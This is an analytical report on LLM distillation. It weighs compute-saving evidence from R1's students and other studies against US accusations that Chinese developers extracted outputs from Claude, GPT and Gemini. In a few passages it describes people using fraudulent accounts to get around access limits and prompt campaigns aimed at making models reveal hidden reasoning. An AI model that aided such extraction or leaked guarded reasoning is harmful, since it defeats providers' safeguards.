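RL did even less for smaller models. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A later RL run raised an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model to 22.3%, while the distilled student of the same size, built on a newer Qwen model, reached 55.5%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation with a small number of examples beat RL on the same base model. The distilled model more often tried a different approach to a problem or commented on its own progress, and the researchers think these habits explain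 much of its advantage.

However, DeepSeek's comparison depends on how good its RL was at the time. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model other researchers had trained with a later RL recipe averaged 93.6% on reasoning problems, compared with 91.4% for the R1 student. Both models started from the same 32-billion-parameter base. As RL methods improve, developers have less need for a teacher to reach a given score, and the compute multiplier falls.

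### A compute ledger for the R1 students

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that Alibaba pretrained these models on 18 trillion tokens. The pretraining compute totals below use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1.

| Student | FLOP for pretraining | FLOP for three passes over R1's text | R1's compute ÷ student's total |
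|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 25 |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.3 |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student was trained with almost as much compute as R1. Each pass over R1's text took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and all three passes together took less than a thousandth of the student's pretraining compute. This shows that distillation can add a valuable skill with very little extra compute when a model has already had a great deal, but not that a student can do without that earlier compute.

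The smaller students are a better test. The 14-billion-parameter student scored higher on all four benchmarks than the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained with RL. Both came from the same family and had trained on the same number of tokens, so the student took well under half as much total compute. A developer using DeepSeek's RL method without a teacher would have needed more than 2.3 times the student's compute to match it. This minimum is probably the fairest estimate of a compute multiplier that these results allow.

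The 7-billion-parameter student beat the larger RL model on AIME and MATH-500 with less than a quarter of the compute, but lost to it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It had a head start in mathematics because DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had specialised in the subject. The table excludes the compute used for that specialisation.

The Qwen base models were not entirely free of distillation either. Alibaba's pretraining data included synthetic text on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, generated by two earlier Qwen models with 72 billion parameters each. All the Qwen models compared here had therefore learned from larger models before any training by DeepSeek.

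DeepSeek downloaded the base models instead of pretraining them itself, so its own compute for the 32-billion-parameter student was only about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the text. DeepSeek had already made the dataset for R1, and creating it took little compute, about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that went into R1's post-training.

Reusing a dataset in this way can determine whether distillation saves energy. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy that each stage of distillation used. When the researchers counted all the energy used to generate the teacher's outputs toward each student, ordinary fine-tuning gave better results per unit of energy. Distillation could become competitive when several students shared the same outputs, as DeepSeek's six did.

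### How large are the savings?

Epoch AI considers the R1 results weak evidence that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective. It finds that the distilled students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

The Qwen scores show that one experiment can produce such different figures because the saving depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500, the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9%, almost the same as Alibaba's own post-trained model with 32 billion, which suggests a saving of about 21 times. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student to match Alibaba's model had 7 billion parameters, which reduces the saving to 4.6 times.

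These comparisons probably overstate the teacher's contribution. Alibaba's model hadn't learned to write long reasoning traces, and RL without any teacher raised its base model's score on MATH-500 to 91.6%. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from reasoning at length, which a developer can also teach through RL. In addition, the best models solve nearly all of MATH-500, so large differences in ability have little effect on the score.

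Epoch AI looks for broader evidence in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their training data and methods in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks. In the published results, an updated version beat Qwen 3 on 7 of 16 tests and lost on the other 9. It won most clearly on following instructions, but lost on GPQA by 57.5% to 67.3%.

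The Olmo team achieved this result by combining distillation with careful selection of pretraining data, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL. Epoch AI therefore treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

A sixfold saving in tokens may also be only a modest benefit, because extra tokens help a model of fixed size less and less. Under Busbridge and colleagues' law for ordinary training, cutting the data for a 32-billion-parameter model from 36 trillion tokens to 6 trillion raises its loss by only about 2%. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, but it suggests that Olmo 3 could have come fairly close to Qwen 3 without any teacher.

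Epoch AI's last piece of evidence is OpenAI's mini models, which it takes to be students of the company's larger ones. Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters, based on how fast they run. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionately less compute to train. Human preference ratings also made the students of 2023 look nearly as good as ChatGPT. Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

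The first case measures compute, the second tokens and the third parameters. All three suggest a severalfold saving on a broad range of tasks, but none isolates the teacher's contribution. The comparison between DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student and its larger RL model comes closer, and its result is consistent with a saving of that size.

### Learning from a thousand examples

The R1 students trained on 800,000 examples, but a student can gain a lot from far fewer. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 difficult questions and used Google's API to get answers from a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 examples across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning traces. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's post-trained 32-billion-parameter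 model on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With forced extra thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 student, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The teacher scored 60.0% on AIME, so the 1,000 traces closed 70% of the gap there. AIME has only 30 problems, however, so each is worth more than three percentage points. In the third row, the software makes the model think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that scores rise with the allowed length whether or not a model has been distilled, mainly because a strict limit cuts its reasoning short. So only the second row measures what the student learned from its teacher.

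The quality of the selection mattered more than the amount of data. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000, while 1,000 random examples gave much worse results. The chosen examples worked even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of their solutions correct.

*LIMO* (2025) reports similar results from 817 examples, with 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. The researchers argue that so few examples can be enough only if the model has already learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues made a similar argument about fine-tuning in 2023. The base models of 2025 had more mathematical knowledge, and they learned how to use it from reasoning traces.

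If that is right, small datasets mainly save a developer the RL needed to bring out the same ability. DeepSeek reported that R1's post-training cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. A developer who avoided only that cost would have a multiplier barely above one. The saving would be larger for models whose developers spend more on RL, or if RL on a small model could never reach the same level, as DeepSeek's results with 7-billion-parameter models suggest.

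Fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't suit every student, though. *LIMR* (2025) compared fine-tuning with RL on limited data and found that RL could be particularly effective for smaller models. It also showed that RL worked as well with 1,389 well-chosen problems as with the full set of 8,523, so careful data selection can benefit RL as well as distillation.

### Gains outside the target

A student could score well on popular benchmarks without becoming a generally better model. The Olmo 3 results help show whether this happened, because Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter R1 student and Alibaba's post-trained model of the same size on a much wider range of tasks than DeepSeek did.

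| Test | Alibaba's model | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
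| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The student was far ahead wherever careful reasoning helps, including on logic puzzles, which made up under 1% of its training tokens. It gained nothing in factual recall and was worse at following instructions and much worse at conversation. It hadn't necessarily lost these abilities, because DeepSeek started from the base model, which had not been through Alibaba's training in conversation. R1 itself improved greatly at conversation in a last round of RL, which raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1% to 87.6% in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had already collected the students' data by then, so the students could not learn from that improvement.

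The table also gives some support to Epoch AI's concern that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks. In these tests, the student scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME but 56.3% on the 2025 contest, which took place after the student's release. The 2025 problems may have been harder, since Qwen 3 also fell, from 80.8% to 70.9%, but the student's drop was larger.

More recent experiments have trained students on a single subject and tested them on others. In *AgentArk* (2026), students trained only on GSM8K maths problems improved at answering questions that combine several facts, understanding long documents and summarising. The larger students improved most consistently. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a student trained only on mathematics raised its score on a set of research-level science questions from 1.7 to 5.0, which is still very low. It also beat its teacher on a physics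 benchmark, apparently because it combined its own strengths with what it had learned. Both papers suggest that students learn ways of reasoning that work in other subjects.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much effort models put into problems with how long people took over them. R1's students matched the human pattern less well than their own base models did. They also matched R1's pattern slightly less well than the base models did, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the students copied the look of long reasoning without learning when a problem needs it. That could make students wasteful or unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. However, the study doesn't measure how many problems they can solve, and benchmarks show real gains there.

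A small student can match a frontier model most easily when the target is narrow. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict which parts of a document readers will pay attention to, using the combined judgements of five frontier models on 10,000 documents. In a preregistered test, the student did as well as the best single frontier model, within the margin of error. It kept 90% of the combined models' advantage over a simple baseline. As with the Wikipedia questions in 2023, distillation worked well because the training data closely resembled the test.

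### How much RL a student still needs

DeepSeek trained its students without RL to show what distillation could do alone, and said that adding RL could improve them substantially. The Olmo team trained on traces and on pairs of answers before adding RL, and saw gains at every stage. Distillation may still reduce how much RL a developer needs.

*RLiD* (2026) measures this gain on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which a model carries out household tasks. With RL alone, students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters used 11 to 14 GPU-hours and succeeded 80 to 86% of the time. Students first trained on 15,224 decisions by a teacher succeeded in 99 to 100% of unfamiliar games before any RL. The RL that followed took 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours, about a fifth as much as RL alone, not counting the teacher's compute.

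Distillation made much less difference on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. After 400 rounds of RL, a student first trained on a teacher's examples solved 60.9% of puzzles, and one trained with RL alone solved 57.9%. A teacher saves a lot of RL only on tasks where the student would otherwise struggle to find good solutions.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers of similar accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its answers short. That teacher's student did worse, which is further evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a teacher is.

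*RL Starts before RL* (2026) tests which kind of distillation best prepares a student for RL. Some students learned from text the teacher had written, and others from their own attempts, as in on-policy distillation. Both groups had access to the teacher's full probabilities. After RL, the students that had learned from their own attempts scored an average of 1.1 or 5.7 points higher across twenty benchmarks, depending on how the researchers compared the teacher's and student's probabilities. A developer that can only buy text is limited to the weaker preparation, unless it has the teacher grade the student's attempts in writing.

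Among the students that trained on their own attempts, one method gave the best scores straight after distillation and another gave the best scores after RL. The first trains a student to avoid anything the teacher would be unlikely to write. The second trains it to cover everything the teacher might write, which seems to leave it with more alternatives to explore in RL. An evaluation that stops at distillation, as DeepSeek's did, can therefore overstate or understate how much a teacher eventually contributes.

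## What US companies and agencies say their records show

Since early 2025, first US companies and then US agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. A developer that distils a rival's model without permission has no reason to publish what it trained on, so much of the evidence comes from the rival. A company that sells access to a model can see which accounts sent requests, when, and what they asked for. These records can show that a developer collected the model's outputs, and roughly how many, but not how many of them it trained on or how much its own models improved.

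### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). Both companies claimed at the time that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to make R1.

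OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, and Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo quote its central claims. OpenAI said it had seen users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party services that hid where requests came from. It said DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said the practice had continued despite its attempts to ban the users responsible.

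OpenAI said it had seen behaviour like DeepSeek's from several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories, as quoted in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), written testimony to the committee from the America First Policy Institute. OpenAI also traced some activity to Russia.

The memo gives specifics about people and methods, but the published reports of it contain no count of requests or tokens. It is therefore much stronger evidence that DeepSeek employees collected outputs than of how much R1 or its successors gained from them. OpenAI also said that developers were using its models to filter training data and to imitate human feedback. A teacher model used in this way can improve a student model without writing any of the text the student trains on, so even a complete count of copied answers would miss part of the teacher's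 contribution.

### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | What linked the campaign to the company |
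|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and using tools over many steps | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

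Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It based them partly on internet addresses and, in some cases, on information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times.

The MiniMax campaign is the most informative because Anthropic found it while it was under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that moves millions of requests so fast must expect the newer model's outputs to be more useful, even though the capacity gap means a stronger teacher isn't always a better one. An ordinary customer might also switch to a new model quickly.

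Anthropic inferred the purpose of the requests from their pattern. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, it looks much more like data collection than ordinary work. The inference is reasonable, but some of the exchanges Anthropic counted may not have been meant for training. Resellers mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Engineers at Chinese AI companies also use Claude to write software, which helps their employer without training its model.

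Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren dated 10 June 2026, ahead of a hearing on AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic alleged that actors linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab, generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

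That is about 1.7 times as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined, and it averages 640,000 a day over 45 days. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each sent about 26 requests a day, no more than a programmer might send in normal use. The volume from a single account would therefore be weak evidence, and the case depends on whether Anthropic correctly linked thousands of accounts to one another and to Alibaba.

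Mahmood says Google and Elon Musk's xAI have also accused Chinese developers. For Google, Mahmood cites a report that the company's threat intelligence group published on the same day as OpenAI's memo. In that report, Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for distillation, rather than Chinese developers in particular. Its main example was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. That number is close to Anthropic's count for DeepSeek and far below its counts for the other companies.

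### From exchanges to training data

A student model learns from tokens, but Anthropic has published neither a token count nor a definition of an exchange. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. It rounded MiniMax's 13 million exchanges down to 10 million and assumed 10,000 tokens for each.

It took that assumption from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

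These averages are plausible if they include everything that passes between the customer and the model. The examples in DeepSeek's R1 dataset averaged more than 5,000 tokens. When a model works on a large program, a single request can include several files and a record of the work so far, which may total tens of thousands of tokens. But most of those tokens come from the customer. The model may reply with a command of only a few hundred tokens, and developers normally train a student model to predict only the reply. If MiniMax mainly collected steps from long programming tasks, 1,000 useful tokens per exchange could be a more accurate estimate.

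The table gives the total for each campaign, in billions of tokens, under three assumptions about the average exchange:

| Campaign | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| Alibaba | 29 | 288 | 720 |

Even the lowest estimate for MiniMax is three times the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its six R1 student models. Lambert compares the text from Claude with the about 20 billion tokens that developers used to fine-tune Olmo 3. He considers ten times that amount reasonable, and thinks the Claude text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It would add little to pretraining by volume, since the highest figure in the table, 720 billion tokens, is 4% of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5.

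More tokens don't necessarily bring a larger benefit, though. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their student model learned about as much from 1,000 chosen traces as from all 59,000. Lambert also points out that a particular teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict. A developer may collect millions of answers and discard most of them.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield between 0.15 and 3.8 billion tokens, and only some of the exchanges concerned reasoning. Lambert thinks they had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model and were probably the work of a small team. The requests for grading also suggest a small effect. DeepSeek's RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model used more than 5 million attempts, so if each of the 150,000 exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered less than 3% of the total. The exchanges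 would have been more useful for training DeepSeek's own grader.

Still, a small number of examples can teach a model a skill it lacks, as those 1,000 traces did. But Muennighoff and colleagues started with a model that hadn't learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek already had R1 and a large supply of its own traces. DeepSeek probably had less to learn from Claude about mathematics than about using tools, which Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on.

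In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert suggests that a teacher is most useful when a developer enters a new field. The developer can fine-tune its model on the teacher's answers, then improve it with more data and extensive RL. During RL, the model has to generate its own attempts, which uses most of the compute. Distillation would therefore become less important as developers spend more on RL, a trend Lambert expects to continue.

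Distillation also lets a developer use more compute than it owns. Lambert argues that Chinese companies often have more money than they can spend on chips, because supplies are restricted, and that paying to use another company's model is one of the few ways around the shortage. Much of this paid work is cleaning and improving existing data, which uses many tokens for each one the student model is trained on.

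### The agencies' advisory

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He said these campaigns let them release models that appear to match US capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

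On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six developers and some of the models each allegedly distilled. The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. They also recommend defences to US companies, including altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

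| Developer | Alleged period | Teachers named | Student or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, from the same four families | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen's programming, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2's reasoning and programming |
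| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and versions of GPT-5 | Step 4's programming and use of tools |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens extracted |

The details for Z.AI also appear in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). The agencies date Alibaba's alleged activity to late 2025, several months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter.

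The advisory shows that the agencies regard the companies' accusations as credible, but it may not be independent evidence. It doesn't identify how much of its information came from the agencies' own intelligence and how much from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the agencies mostly compiled what those companies told them, the advisory adds detail to the accusations but does little to confirm them.

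### Dates that do not fit

Anyone can check one part of the advisory against the models' public release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the 12 teachers to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those teachers were available. It updated both models later, so the table shows the first version of V3 or R1 released after each teacher.

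| Teacher | Teacher's release | First version of V3 or R1 to follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
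| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product name. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025, although the first could be the older GPT-4o mini. So at least eight of the 12 teachers, and probably ten, came out too late to have taught the original V3 or R1.

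The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek could have trained the updated R1 on text from Gemini, for example, and FDD notes that some developers suspected it did. The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem, probably for a similar reason. Google released Gemini 3 Pro a few weeks after MiniMax released M2, but before the first update to M2. StepFun's teacher models, by contrast, were all available within the period that the agencies give.

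The agencies say that DeepSeek had distilled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by the middle of 2025, but the companies released these models between August and the end of September that year. Later versions can't explain this discrepancy. Either the campaign lasted longer than the advisory indicates, or someone combined lists from different periods.

Other entries also suggest hasty editing. The 18 teachers listed for Moonshot include both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same image model. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone download it and train on its outputs, so distilling it involves no unauthorised access. Lambert disputes a separate claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, arguing that Fable 5 probably came out too late.

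None of these mistakes disproves the campaigns, since agencies can summarise good evidence carelessly. But the dates matter a great deal for the question of compute, because DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency comes largely from the original V3 and R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a small version of one of them could have been teachers for those two models. None of these produced long reasoning traces, and GPT-4o scored far below R1 on the AIME, so R1 can't have learned most of its mathematical reasoning by imitating GPT-4o.

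OpenAI's o1 would have been a more plausible teacher. It came out before R1, and Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its safeguards to obtain hidden reasoning traces. But the agencies' list does not include o1. The list may be incomplete, but it offers little support for the claim that distillation from US models explains R1.

### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't measure how much the models gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the teacher's text, or at least know what share of the training data came from the teacher, and the agencies report no such comparison.

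Mahmood, who argues for a strong government response, concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has accelerated Chinese AI. Lambert doubts that it is a crucial factor even in post-training, because the Chinese companies' published research shows that they are very good at RL. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Anthropic's counts are compatible with each of these views, which is the main reason to treat the agencies' use of the word "core" as a judgement.

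The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. The figure is certainly incomplete, since DeepSeek itself said that it covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Adding the price of the teachers' answers might not change the $5.6 million figure much, though. In 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models. At that price, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $56,000, or 1% of the figure, using the highest estimate of their total length, 3.8 billion tokens. By the same method, a campaign as large as MiniMax's would cost just under $5 million and nearly double the figure, but nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek collected that much before it released V3.

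### What the accusers stand to gain

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods and an approximate example of a prompt, but not the logs or the accounts. Independent researchers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic attributed the traffic to the right companies, or whether it counted a long programming session as one exchange or as a hundred.

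The accusers also have commercial and political interests in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models and compete with Chinese developers that give theirs away or sell them cheaply. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic was calling for the government's help in June 2026 while investors were considering its planned share sale. A company that blames its rivals' progress on copying makes its own research look better, but it also tells investors that rivals can copy its main product.

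Anthropic has long supported export controls on advanced chips, and it defends them in its February post. It argues that strong Chinese models built with few chips would not show that the controls have failed, because Chinese developers' progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and distillation at scale also requires advanced chips.

The reply is only partly convincing. A teacher's outputs give a student ability that its own compute can't explain, as the R1 students show. But extracting those outputs takes the student's developer few chips, because the American company runs the teacher. Training a student with 10 billion active parameters for one pass over 130 billion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.2% of the compute Alibaba used to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Chip controls therefore restrict pretraining and RL much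 more than distillation. Lambert points out that getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

The government also had reason to present its complaints forcefully, because it was preparing for negotiations with China. Kratsios made his accusation a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the advisory appeared shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, at which officials expected to discuss AI.

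These interests give good reason to doubt the broad conclusions about strategy and cost, but less reason to doubt that the campaigns took place. Several competing companies reported similar behaviour, and Anthropic gave specific numbers, dates and names that would embarrass it if they proved false.

### How Beijing and the companies have answered

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to requests for comment when OpenAI's memo became public in February 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In April, the embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

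Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory the day after it was published. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-owned Global Times that the commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, but described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

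The charge of a double standard has some merit. American developers do distil models, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that several of them face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on copyrighted work without permission. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to the unauthorised access and the scale. But if distillation is as common as the commerce ministry says, it is harder to believe that Chinese models gained nothing from American ones.

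## What published documents and the models' own outputs reveal

Although outsiders can't inspect the companies' access records, they can read what Chinese researchers have published about their own use of American models and search a model's outputs for traces of the stronger model it was distilled from.

### Chinese papers, patents and job notices

In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Distillation in China has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, according to the report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Researchers have US models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies develop software to automate this, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller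 domestic models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query. Government documents encourage distillation because it makes AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

In August, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents by military-linked researchers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified them and found about two dozen more cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes one case from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Researchers there used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military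 networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

Some of the military cases may not involve an American teacher model. In two of them, researchers shrank image models to run on drones or other field equipment, and the story names no US model. The American teacher models it does name were small or old, and the student models were built for narrow tasks. Reporters looking for distillation also don't collect a random sample of documents, so neither review shows what share of Chinese AI projects depends on US models.

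### What three of the papers measured

Three papers in the November review report how well their student models performed. The oldest, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), is by Huang, Zou and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. OpenAI hid its o1 model's internal reasoning, so the researchers prompted o1 to write out long solutions to mathematics problems. They chose about 5,000 solutions in which o1 reflected on its own work, translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, and fine-tuned Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the resulting 10,750 examples in both languages.

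| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions adapted from Auto-J | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions adapted from LIMA | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Safety, average of three tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| English factual questions | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Chinese factual questions (Chinese SimpleQA) | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Chinese factual questions (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |

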